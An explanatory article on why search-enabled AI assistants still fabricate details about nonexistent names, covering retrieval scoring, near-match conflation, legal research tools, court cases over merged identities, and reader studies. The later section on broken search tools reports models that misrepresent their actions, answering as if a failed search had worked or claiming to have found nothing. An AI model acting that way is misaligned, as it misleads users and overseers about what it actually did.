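# How web search and retrieval affect AI fabrication about things that do not exist

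## What a search-enabled assistant does with a question about something that does not exist

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text and then produce a reply by predicting one small piece of text after another. People ask them about named things of every kind, and some of those things do not exist. The user may have misremembered a title, or heard the name from someone who made it up. Such a person, place, event, product, work or term is a nonexistent entity. If the assistant states invented details about it as if they were facts, the result is a fabrication. (Researchers mostly use the wider word "hallucination", which covers confident falsehoods of any sort.)

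Although many assistants can now search the web before they answer, they can still treat an invented name as real. Hardly anyone writes about a thing that does not exist, so a search should find nothing, and the assistant can then report that. But several steps lie between the question and the reply, and all of them can fail to catch the invented name.

### The route from question to answer

Storyhouse is a made-up bookstore in Hong Kong, used as an example in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025). They had language models invent names for businesses, events and products, and kept only names for which a web search found nothing. Their example of a bad reply describes Storyhouse as a shop known for its unique collections of novels.

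That reply is closed-book, meaning the model answered from training alone. A search-enabled assistant, a model that can run searches and read the results while answering, takes more steps.

First, the model has to issue a search request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, or on something outside its training data, and answers directly when the request concerns established facts or the fundamentals of science. A question about a particular shop probably triggers a search, but one about a made-up scientific term may not, because the term looks like textbook material. The model then answers from its training alone, even though the search tool was available.

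The model then writes a search query. In Anthropic's worked example, it turns a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born into "claude shannon birth date". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and may send narrower ones after the first results come in. For the bookshop, a likely query is "Storyhouse bookstore Hong Kong", and many real pages match "bookstore" and "Hong Kong".

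The search engine then returns a ranked list of pages. For an invented name, the list can be empty. Anthropic's system distinguishes this from a failed search, which returns an error code. But an engine that matches loosely may well return pages such as a guide to Hong Kong's bookstores or the website of a similarly named shop in another city. A page like the shop's website is a near match. If no page is about the Storyhouse in the question, the search result counts as empty, even if the list is long.

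The text of those pages then goes into the model's input, alongside the question. Fetching documents and adding them to the input is called retrieval. The basic version of Anthropic's tool adds every result. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs code that filters the results, so only what looks relevant is added.

Finally, the model writes an answer. It can draw on the retrieved text, but it can also draw on its training, and it can still make things up. An answer is grounded when it is based on retrieved documents that support it. Google's developer documentation for Gemini describes how the system marks grounding with annotations that link parts of an answer to web addresses. These annotations suit positive claims better than a statement that the search found nothing, which has no page to link to.

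### What the user may get back

| Outcome | What the assistant does | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | States invented details about the nonexistent entity as facts | "Storyhouse opened in 2011 and specialises in illustrated novels." |
| Conflation | Gives the facts of one entity as facts about another | "Storyhouse is a family-run shop with a café upstairs" (the family and the café belong to a near match in another city). |
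| Report of absence | Tells the user that it searched and found no trace of the named entity | "I searched for a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse and found no mention of one." |
| Abstention without a reason | Declines to give the requested answer and leaves it there | "I can't help with that." |
| False denial | States that something real does not exist | "There is no bookshop in Paris called Shakespeare and Company." |

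The last row, false denial, needs a real shop because Storyhouse doesn't exist, so denying its existence would be correct. The table includes false denial because it is the opposite mistake to fabrication. A system tuned to say that something doesn't exist whenever it has the slightest doubt would never fabricate, but it would also tell people that real but obscure things don't exist.

Three statements tend to get confused: "I do not know", "I searched and found nothing", and "It does not exist". The first is about the model's knowledge, the second is about particular queries to one search engine on one day, and the third is about the world. If a shop opened last week and has no website yet, an assistant could truthfully give the first two answers but would be wrong to give the third. The second is the easiest to check. Anthropic's system returns the queries, the results and a count of the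 searches along with the answer, so a developer can catch an assistant that reports a search it never ran, or that reports finding nothing when the search service was down.

### How often models fabricate without search

Judging what search adds requires knowing how often a model fabricates without it, known as the closed-book rate. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) is the largest test of that rate. It contains 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are terms and the rest are entities such as festivals, elections and accidents.

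The researchers made the terms by replacing words in real ones, sometimes with words they had spliced together. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, they took a common frame from real names, such as "Battle for", and added a rarer piece from the same category to make "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books and academic papers containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and discarded any with an exact match. This check is good but imperfect, because something real can be missing from the collection, which ends in 2023.

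Another language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and the hallucination rate is the share of replies that were not abstentions. Six widely used open models, all small by current standards, answered questions about the whole set. Their rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
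| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

On average, the models were wrong 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether the thing exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. Gemma 3 raises both averages, but the error rate still roughly doubles without it, from about 10% to about 23%.

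Part of the gap may come from the names. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list, and a reader who knows that levamisole is a drug can work out what the phrase would mean if doctors used it. A model that gives this meaning without a caveat has hallucinated under the benchmark's rule, but this is a milder error than placing a made-up train crash in a town. The objection applies less to the entity names.

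One of those entities is the "Delta Air train crash". Asked where it happened, Gemma 3 answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave a second name for the disaster. Mistral replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a shuttle-train collision at Los Angeles airport, with a date. Whether a reply like Mistral's counts as a hallucination depends on the judge. Jung and Gonen's judge could accept expressions of uncertainty, requests for context or an answer to a revised question as abstention. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which any specific guess is a hallucination, even a hedged one. Rates from the two tests are therefore not comparable.

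Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, most of them on samples of around a thousand names. Larger models did not always fabricate less. When asked what invented terms meant, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fabricated 50.9% of the time and the 8-billion version 26.4%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, had one of the widest gaps between question types. At its low reasoning setting, it went wrong on 4.1% of existence questions about terms and 54.8% of meaning questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong on 2.8% of existence questions about terms and 35.0% of meaning questions, but its two rates for entities were nearly equal, at 29.3% and 28.6%. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the results are a baseline for thinking about search, and we can infer little from them about the best systems of late 2026.

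A model can also accept few invented names because it declines many questions of all kinds. In HalluLens, average rates of accepting invented names ran from 6.9% to 86.4% across 13 models. The largest Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate, but it also declined 56.8% of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. GPT-4o accepted 42.3% of the invented names and declined only 4.1% of the Wikipedia questions. Models seem to differ in their willingness to answer at least as much as in what they know. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests how well models recognise names, found a similar split between one cluster of models that often declined and another that always produced a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person.

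### Why the wording of the question matters

Unlike "Does Storyhouse exist?", the question "When did Storyhouse open?" assumes that the shop exists. In ordinary text, a question of that form is usually about something real and is usually followed by a date, so a date fits the pattern. To avoid giving one, the model has to reject the question's premise.

Presupposition cannot be the whole explanation. "When?" presupposes existence as much as "What does it mean?", but Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less on dates (1.4%) than on plain existence questions (10.0%). Jung and Gonen suggest that how open-ended a question is also matters. A date must be specific, whereas almost any fluent paragraph will pass for a meaning. Their results for questions about a word's origin or practical uses, which are similarly open-ended, fit this explanation.

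Training also encourages models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. When developers tune models to do well on such tests, the models learn to guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

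Guessing sometimes gives the right answer about an obscure real person such as Kalai, but never about an invented one. Without search, a model has little basis for telling the two apart, and a habit of guessing about rare things carries over to things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen found that models' abstention rates for invented names correlated more strongly with their rates for rare real names (0.755) than with their rates for common real names (0.322).

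Models have some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) separated the internal activity of Google's small Gemma 2 models into distinct components. Some "known" components were active almost only on names about which the model could recall facts, while other "unknown" components were active almost only on names it didn't recognize. For example, "Yellow Submarine" as a Beatles song activated the first kind, and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second. When the researchers amplified the "unknown" component, the smaller model declined to answer nearly every question. When they amplified the "known" component, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player it had previously declined to discuss, although this lowered refusals only slightly across all their questions. So a model can have information that a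 name is unfamiliar and still answer the question.

Even where that signal works, it cannot separate obscure things from imaginary ones. Search seemed like the remedy because it puts that difference into the model's input. An obscure bookstore in Hong Kong probably has a web page, or at least a customer complaint online, and an imaginary one has neither. Google's documentation lists fewer hallucinations among the benefits of grounding, and Jung and Gonen remark that commercial assistants with search often do abstain when asked about invented names. The remedy relies on the search returning nothing that resembles the invented thing, and on the model reporting when its input holds no answer.

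## How a search for an invented name returns facts about a real one

Search engines rank pages by how well they match a query, without checking whether the thing in the query exists. An assistant that searches for Storyhouse, the imaginary bookstore, can therefore retrieve many true facts about other shops.

How a search for an invented name returns facts about a real one depends on how the search engine matches queries to pages. Some engines compare words, some compare meanings, and many do both.

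### Matching words

The usual formula for matching words is BM25, which information-retrieval researchers developed in the 1990s. For a query Q and a document D, it gives each query word t a score and adds the scores up:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

Here f(t, D) is the number of times the word appears in the document, |D| is the document's length, and L is the average length in the collection. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much a page gains from repeating a word, and b, often 0.75, lowers the scores of long pages. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. In a collection of N documents, of which n(t) contain the word, one common version is:

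IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

Suppose a collection holds a million pages. "Bookstore" appears on 2,000 of them, "Hong" and "Kong" on 20,000 each, and "Storyhouse" on none. The weights are about 6.2 for "bookstore", 3.9 each for "Hong" and "Kong", and 14.5 for "Storyhouse". An average-length guide to Hong Kong's bookstores that uses "bookstore", "Hong" and "Kong" once each scores 6.2 + 3.9 + 3.9 = 14.0. "Storyhouse" has the largest weight in the query, but it appears on no page, so it adds nothing to any score. If no other page scores higher, the guide ranks first.

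The score gives little indication that the name went unmatched. The guide scores 14.0 for "Storyhouse bookstore Hong Kong", where it matches every word except the name, and would score the same for "bookstore Hong Kong", where it matches every word. An engine that required every word to match would return an empty list, which is easier to interpret. But it would also miss pages that spell a real name slightly differently, so a general search engine has good reason to accept partial matches.

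Invented names made of ordinary words are harder still. The "Delta Air train crash", one of the made-up events in PhantomBench, contains no unusual words. A news story about an airline, an airport train and a crash could match all four words without describing any such event. Only word order would reveal the mismatch, and the basic BM25 formula ignores it.

### Matching meanings

The second method uses embeddings. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. The engine computes the embeddings of its pages in advance. When a query arrives, it computes one more embedding and looks for the pages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors q and d:

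cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If each text were represented by only two numbers, a query at (3, 4) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, with a page at (4, 3) and a cosine of 0 with a page at (4, −3). The closer the cosine is to 1, the more similar the texts are supposed to be.

The engine then returns the k pages with the highest cosines, where k is a number the developer has chosen, such as 3 or 10. Any collection of at least k pages has k closest pages, whatever the query is, so an embedding search always returns results unless the developer adds another test.

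The table shows how this could work for two queries. One asks about Storyhouse, assuming nobody has written a page about the invented shop. The other asks about a real but obscure Hong Kong bookstore, mentioned online only in a customer's complaint in a long forum thread. The similarity scores are invented for illustration.

| Page | Query about Storyhouse | Query about the obscure real shop |
|---|---|---|
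| Guide to Hong Kong's bookstores | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Website of a similarly named shop in another city | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| History of bookselling in Hong Kong | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Forum thread with the complaint | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Hiking guide to Lantau Island | 0.31 | 0.30 |

With k set to 3, the Storyhouse query returns the guide, the other shop's website and the history, none of which is about Storyhouse. The query about the real shop returns the guide, the history and, last, the forum thread, which is the only useful page.

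The engine could discard pages that score below a cut-off, but no single cut-off works for both queries. It would have to be above 0.82 to remove every irrelevant page from the Storyhouse results, and no higher than 0.68 to keep the forum thread, the only page about the shop, in the other query's results. At 0.70, the Storyhouse query still returns all three of its irrelevant pages, while the other query loses the forum thread. At 0.85, both queries return nothing.

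The scores in the table are made up, but there are two reasons to expect this pattern. One embedding summarises a whole passage, so a name that appears once in a long thread affects it only slightly. The name may also have been absent from the network's training data, in which case the network represents it using pieces it was trained on, such as "story" and "house". As a result, the embedding reflects the general topic, bookstores in Hong Kong, much more than the name.

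### When the name changes before the search

Sometimes the engine never receives the invented name, because an earlier step has replaced it with a real one.

Spelling correction is the older way for this to happen. A textbook corrector considers each word c that the user might have meant and picks the one with the highest value of

P(c) × P(typed word | c)

The first factor is how common c is, and the second is how likely someone is to produce the typed word when they mean c. "Storyhouse" is one letter away from "storehouse". Suppose that "storehouse" makes up one in a million of the words people type, and that one in 10,000 attempts at it comes out as "storyhouse". Multiplying the two gives one in ten billion. If "Storyhouse" is missing from the corrector's data and gets a nominal frequency of one in a trillion, "storehouse" scores about 100 times higher. These numbers are only illustrative,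 and modern correctors also take the surrounding words into account. But any corrector that gives more weight to common words will be biased against a name that nobody has typed before. That bias is usually helpful, since most unfamiliar strings are typing errors.

A search engine may show a person a notice that it has corrected the query, but a model may receive only the resulting pages, depending on how the developer has connected the search tool.

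Language models can also replace a name when they rewrite the user's question into a query. Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues (2025) use this ability deliberately in *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models*. Entity linking is the task of matching names in a text to entries in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. Given the sentence "Angelina met her partner Brad and her father Jon in AK", their system uses a Llama 3 model to expand "Angelina" to "Angelina Jolie" and "AK" to "Alaska", which makes both much easier to look up.

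The expansion helps because the short names refer to real people and places that the model knows. The same habit could do harm when the name is invented. A model asked about the song "Turquoise Submarine" might well search for "Yellow Submarine", and every result would then give accurate, detailed information about the wrong song.

Vollmers and colleagues found that their system sometimes predicted Wikipedia titles that do not exist, so they discarded any prediction that did not exactly match an entry in a dictionary of all real titles. This check works well against made-up titles, but it cannot catch a real title, such as "Yellow Submarine", that the system has substituted for the name in the text.

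### Deciding that a name has no entry

Long before chatbots, researchers were working on how a program should decide that a name has no match in its knowledge base. Some names in any text have no entry there, and the correct output for them is "NIL". Researchers call this decision NIL prediction.

The simplest rule resembles the cut-off for search results. The program gives each candidate entry e a score s(m, e) for a mention m and picks the entry with the highest score. If that score reaches a threshold τ, the program links the mention to the entry. Otherwise, it outputs NIL.

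Rare names cause the same problem here as in the bookstore table. An obscure person's entry may be only two sentences long, so even a correct link may get a low score. A famous entity has a long entry full of associated words, so it can score well even when the mention refers to somebody else. If τ is high, the program marks obscure real things as absent, and if it is low, the program links unknown names to well-known entities.

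Better scoring helps somewhat. Some systems add a second model that processes the mention and each candidate together, which Vollmers and colleagues describe as a way to improve accuracy over encoding the two separately. Such a model could detect that the shop in the question is in Hong Kong and the shop on the website is not. But it still outputs a score, and developers still have to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. They could tune that threshold on examples, though rare names have few of them.

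Some tests in this field have given systems no credit for recognising that a name has no entry in the knowledge base. Vollmers and colleagues, for example, report a standard measure that counts only the names that do have one. Most tests of language models similarly give no credit for answering "I don't know".

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran a question-answering track in which teams' programs looked for answers in a fixed collection of documents. In 2001 the organisers began to include questions with no known answer in the collection, and they counted NIL as the correct response to those. A program that always returned NIL would have got most questions wrong, because most did have an answer.

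TREC's task was still easier in one respect than the one a search-enabled assistant faces. The collection was closed, so people could check reasonably well whether it contained an answer. Saying that the documents contain no answer is also a more modest claim than saying that a person does not exist. A question about a real person's birthplace gets NIL if the collection happens not to mention it.

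### A fictional judge and a real case

Once a near match is in the model's input, only the model can still prevent the mistake. It has to detect that the page is about something else, even though the search tool returned it for that name and the user asked as if the thing exists. The page often also contains the kind of fact the user wants, such as an opening date.

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which tested legal research tools that retrieve documents from legal databases and have a language model write the answer. The researchers asked one of these tools, Lexis+ AI, for some notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional.

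Lexis+ AI listed *Luther v. Locke* as one of the judge's notable opinions. Its answer gave a citation number, a court (the Eastern District of Virginia) and a decision date (January 11, 2010). According to the answer, the plaintiff filed a notice of appeal against "Judge Ellis's decision" but failed to pursue the appeal properly.

*Luther v. Locke* is a real case, and the citation leads to it. Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, which concerned an earlier decision by Judge Ellis. The opinion is not notable, since it is unpublished and has been cited only once outside its own direct history. The reply's second sentence mentioned another judge, which was a clue that something was wrong, but neither the model nor any later check in the product caught it.

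Magesh and colleagues think the error probably came from embedding similarity. The word "judge" appears nine times in the roughly 900-word opinion, and the plaintiff was William Luther. So the text resembles a query about "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten", although "Luther" is the judge's first name in the query and the plaintiff's surname in the case.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not look inside the product to confirm it. Plain word matching might have picked the same case, since the words "judge" and "Luther" both appear in it. Whichever method was responsible, "Wilgarten", the most important part of the query, seems to have had too little influence on the results.

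LexisNexis, which makes the tool, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Luther v. Locke* met that standard in a narrow sense, because the link led to a real case. Magesh and colleagues argue that errors like this can be more dangerous than an invented case. A lawyer who looks up an invented case won't find it, but *Luther v. Locke* exists, so the lawyer has to read the opinion to see that somebody else wrote it.

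The main study behind this example used 202 legal questions. The researchers registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before testing, so that they could not choose questions according to the results. They tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and compared them with GPT-4 without retrieval. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. An additional grader agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

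An answer counted as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62% of the questions, probably because it searches only a library of practice guides. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three.

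The researchers found that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 20% of Westlaw's, though a hallucination could have several causes. Some of these errors involved legal terms with similar names. Asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which deals with mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept.

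Twenty-two of the questions rested on a false premise, and the tools did better on these than on any other type. One was a request for a case showing that government negligence can violate a person's right to due process. Lexis+ AI replied that intentional interference can violate this right but negligence cannot, and cited supporting cases. Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 also corrected many of the false premises. Ask Practical Law AI rarely hallucinated on these questions, but it refused to answer most of them.

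That is thin evidence that the tools handle invented names well. There were only 22 questions, and graders were more generous with them, counting a refusal as correct if it mentioned finding no pertinent sources. More importantly, the category was about users who misunderstand the law. A model may already have the legal knowledge to reject a wrong idea about negligence, and GPT-4 did so without searching. But to reject Judge Wilgarten, a tool has to notice that the name is missing from its sources.

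The rates are also dated, because they describe products from the spring of 2024, although the journal version came out in 2025. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests. How the Wilgarten error arose is of more lasting interest than the percentages.

### "Did you mean…?"

A near match can also be useful. If a user has misremembered a name, the similar real thing may be exactly what they wanted.

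Suppose a search for Storyhouse, an invented bookstore in Hong Kong, finds a similarly named shop in another city that opened in 1998. An assistant that replies "Storyhouse opened in 1998" has conflated the two. It could instead say that it found no bookstore called Storyhouse in Hong Kong but did find a shop with a similar name that opened elsewhere in 1998, and ask whether the user meant that one. This reply attributes the date to the correct shop and lets the user, who is in the best position to know, decide whether it is the right one.

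A reply can fall between these. "You are probably thinking of the shop that opened in 1998" names the alternative without stating that the search for Storyhouse found nothing. Jung and Gonen count this as one of five kinds of abstention, in which the model treats the name as a typing error or a mix-up with another name and gives information about a similar thing instead.

Such information can be wrong. Jung and Gonen manually checked 64 replies in which models had abstained from answering about an invented name. In 23 of them (35.9%), the model also made specific factual claims about related things. The researchers looked up these claims on the web and found something false or invented in 11 of the 23 replies (17.2% of all 64).

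One of their printed examples concerns the Delta Air train crash. Qwen 3 8B correctly answered that no such event appeared to be well documented. It then described a related incident from 2017, in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane. This incident also appears to be invented. A reader may be inclined to trust the model about the second event because it did not confirm the first.

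The 17.2% is a rough figure because it comes from so few replies, and the true rate for these models could easily be 10% or 28%. The models were also working closed-book, and search might help because a model that suggests an alternative can take its facts from a page about that alternative instead of from memory. Still, the result means that a benchmark's abstention rate overstates how many replies are free of fabrication.

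### Mergers of real people and companies

Search-based answers also mix up real people and companies. As with invented names, the answer attributes facts about one party to another, though here both parties exist. These errors are better documented than most errors about invented names, because a real company can go to court.

Two German courts ruled on such errors in 2026. The first case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The two related publishing companies that sued said that someone had searched for their business's name and the German word for "scam" in January 2026. According to the overview text reproduced in the judgment of LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, there were indeed signs of fraud at "Verlagshaus24 (also known as Medienverlag24)".

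The publishers told the court that they had nothing to do with the other companies in the overview. The names are similar, since "Verlagshaus24" means roughly "publishing house 24" and "Medienverlag24" means "media publisher 24". A search engine that compares words or meanings could easily treat them as close, although the judgment's description of the service does not cover how Google's system ranked its sources. The overview also used the words "also known as", which presented the two businesses as one rather than as two with similar names.

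On May 28, 2026, the court issued an injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims, including the supposed link to the other companies. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), which quotes the news site The Decoder, the court found that the AI had mixed up information about other companies and the publishers. The connection did not appear in any of the linked sources. If that is right, the search returned pages about other companies, and the model merged their contents with information about the publishers. Google said it would appeal.

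LG München I notes that later versions of the overview included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that came up in similar contexts. So the system could produce text that distinguished the two, at least after the publishers had complained.

Pfitzer (2026) describes the second case in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. The regional court in Aachen decided it on September 24, 2026. The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital. In August, a colleague noticed that Google's AI Mode gave false information when someone searched for the doctor's name together with the German word for suspension from duties. It said the doctor had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this had happened to another former professor.

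Pfitzer does not say that the two professors share a name, so the resemblance may have been in their careers. The query probably also played a part. There was presumably no page about this doctor's suspension, because it never happened, and the best matches for the rest of the query were about somebody else's suspension. A search for an invented name is similar, because part of the query matches well and the crucial part matches nothing.

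The doctor twice asked Google to correct the answer, and Google declined. The court thought Google could easily have checked, because its own AI would have concluded that the statements were false if given the doctor's objections. The court assumed the model would have behaved this way, and its remark doesn't show how often a model would catch such an error unprompted.

Court cases don't show how common these mergers are, because people sue over damaging errors and are unlikely to sue when an assistant gives the wrong opening date for a bookstore.

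### Whether readers notice

Search-enabled assistants usually link to their sources, so a careful reader could catch mistakes the model missed. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search results next to an AI's answer help people spot errors.

They recruited adults in the United States and analysed the responses of 560. Each participant saw nine questions with answers that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 had written. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. The researchers had told the models to produce the errors and had checked that the resulting answers were wrong. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

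One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group ran its own searches, starting from a query that the researchers had typed in and participants could change.

| Group | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
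| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of wrong answers, by about the same amount whether or not they had run the search themselves. Running their own search also made them trust correct answers slightly more. But the improvement was modest. Even with search results, participants rated minor hallucinations about 3.4 out of 5, on the accurate side of the scale.

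Both groups with search results also rated the AI model lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 in the group without them. A company that makes its assistant's errors easier to see may therefore have less satisfied users, although people asking their own questions may value the chance to check answers more than the paid participants did.

The conditions were more favourable than they would be for an invented name. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. A participant could compare the two texts and see that they disagreed. Nahar and colleagues suggest that future studies should vary the quality of the search results, including irrelevant and inaccurate ones.

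Near matches would be a hard version of that test. When an assistant confuses Storyhouse with another shop, the page next to its answer matches it on the opening date, the café and the family that runs the shop, and only the shop's name is different.

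## Why models still invent an answer when the search finds nothing relevant

Suppose a search for Storyhouse, the imaginary Hong Kong bookstore, finds no shop with a similar name. The model has nothing to confuse it with, so it only has to report that it found nothing. Models often do this, but they can also give an opening date that appears nowhere in their input. The user may trust that date more because the assistant searched first.

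How easily a model can avoid this depends partly on how the search failed.

### Four ways for a search to fail

| What the search tool returns | What the model sees | What models tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| An error | A code or message indicating that the search did not work | Older models often answered as if it had worked. More recent ones usually admit the failure. |
| No documents | An empty list | At least one commercial product seems to decline in most such cases. |
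| Irrelevant documents | For example, a hiking guide to Lantau Island | Some models build an answer from memory or from the wording of the question. |
| Documents on the right subject that lack the answer | For example, a guide to Hong Kong's bookstores that never mentions Storyhouse | Some products usually decline, and others almost always answer. |

The problem probably gets harder to notice further down the table. An error message is explicit, but with the bookstore guide, the model has to read the whole text and notice that one name is missing.

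The model's input does not always show whether a search failed or found nothing. If a developer's software turns an error into an empty list, the model may report that it found nothing when no search took place.

### Broken search tools

Models sometimes answer even after receiving an error message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, earlier models would invent information when a tool such as web browsing was unreliable. OpenAI measured how often this happened by setting tasks that required browsing while the tools for it were broken. It counted a reply as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

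OpenAI also tested the models on a set of chart questions with all the images removed, and on coding tasks. The table compares the percentage of deceptive replies from GPT-5 Thinking and from o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 |
| Missing images | 87 | 9 |
| Coding tasks | 47 | 17 |

The missing-image test resembles a question about a nonexistent entity. Asking what a chart shows assumes there is a chart, just as asking when Storyhouse opened assumes there is a shop. On this test, o3 was deceptive 87% of the time.

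These rates measure deception, which is not quite the same as fabrication. A model that invents a fact but admits that its search failed may not count as deceptive, while one that gives a correct fact from memory but attributes it to a search could.

GPT-5 did better than o3 after OpenAI trained it on tasks similar to those in the test. OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. GPT-5 might therefore do worse on kinds of failure it was not trained on.

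One result in the same report supports this caution. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public test that includes unanswerable and badly posed questions. GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This may be because an unanswerable question comes with no error code.

OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so the 2025 rates are no guide to those of its current models. It has continued to test for the problem. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a broken search tool, under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a section on "blocker deception".

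Tests with deliberately broken tools also reveal little about how often users meet the problem, because tools normally work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model replace the last reply with its own, and used software to label deceptive behaviour. It concluded that the new model was unlikely to bring a very large increase in such behaviour. This compares the new model only with the earlier one, so a problem that was already common could stay common without the check detecting it.

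### Questions that a document collection could not answer

More often, the search tool works but the results don't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested what three commercial products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, do in that case. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for systems that retrieve documents and have a language model write the answer. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai.

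They took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test, collected one web document for each, and uploaded the same collection to every product. They later found that the collection lacked the answers to 18 of the questions, and kept those questions to test whether the products would decline to answer. In August 2026 they put every question to each product three times, which gave 54 trials per product on the 18 unanswerable questions. Any answer to one of these counted as a violation, even if it was correct.

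| Product | Underlying model | Trials answered, out of 54 | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 3 |

The percentages measure how often a product went beyond its documents. They overstate how often it gave false information, because many of those answers were correct. The rates for wrong answers alone are 37% for Google's product, 11% for OpenAI's and 6% for CustomGPT.ai's.

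The higher figures could be the better guide for nonexistent entities. No model has memorised a correct opening date for Storyhouse, so any specific answer would be wrong. A product that answered questions about invented names as readily as Google's answered these 18 questions would fabricate almost every time. But the 18 came from a test of real facts, and a model may hesitate more over a name it doesn't recognise. When a product searches a company's private documents, Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same policy to produce fabrications, though they acknowledge they did not test this.

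Eighteen questions is a small sample, and repeating them adds little information because the products mostly behaved the same way each time. Counted by question, CustomGPT.ai's product and OpenAI's differed by only one, three against four, which could easily be chance, but the gap between those two and Google's is far too large to be chance. All three products ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the same models might behave differently with more time to reason.

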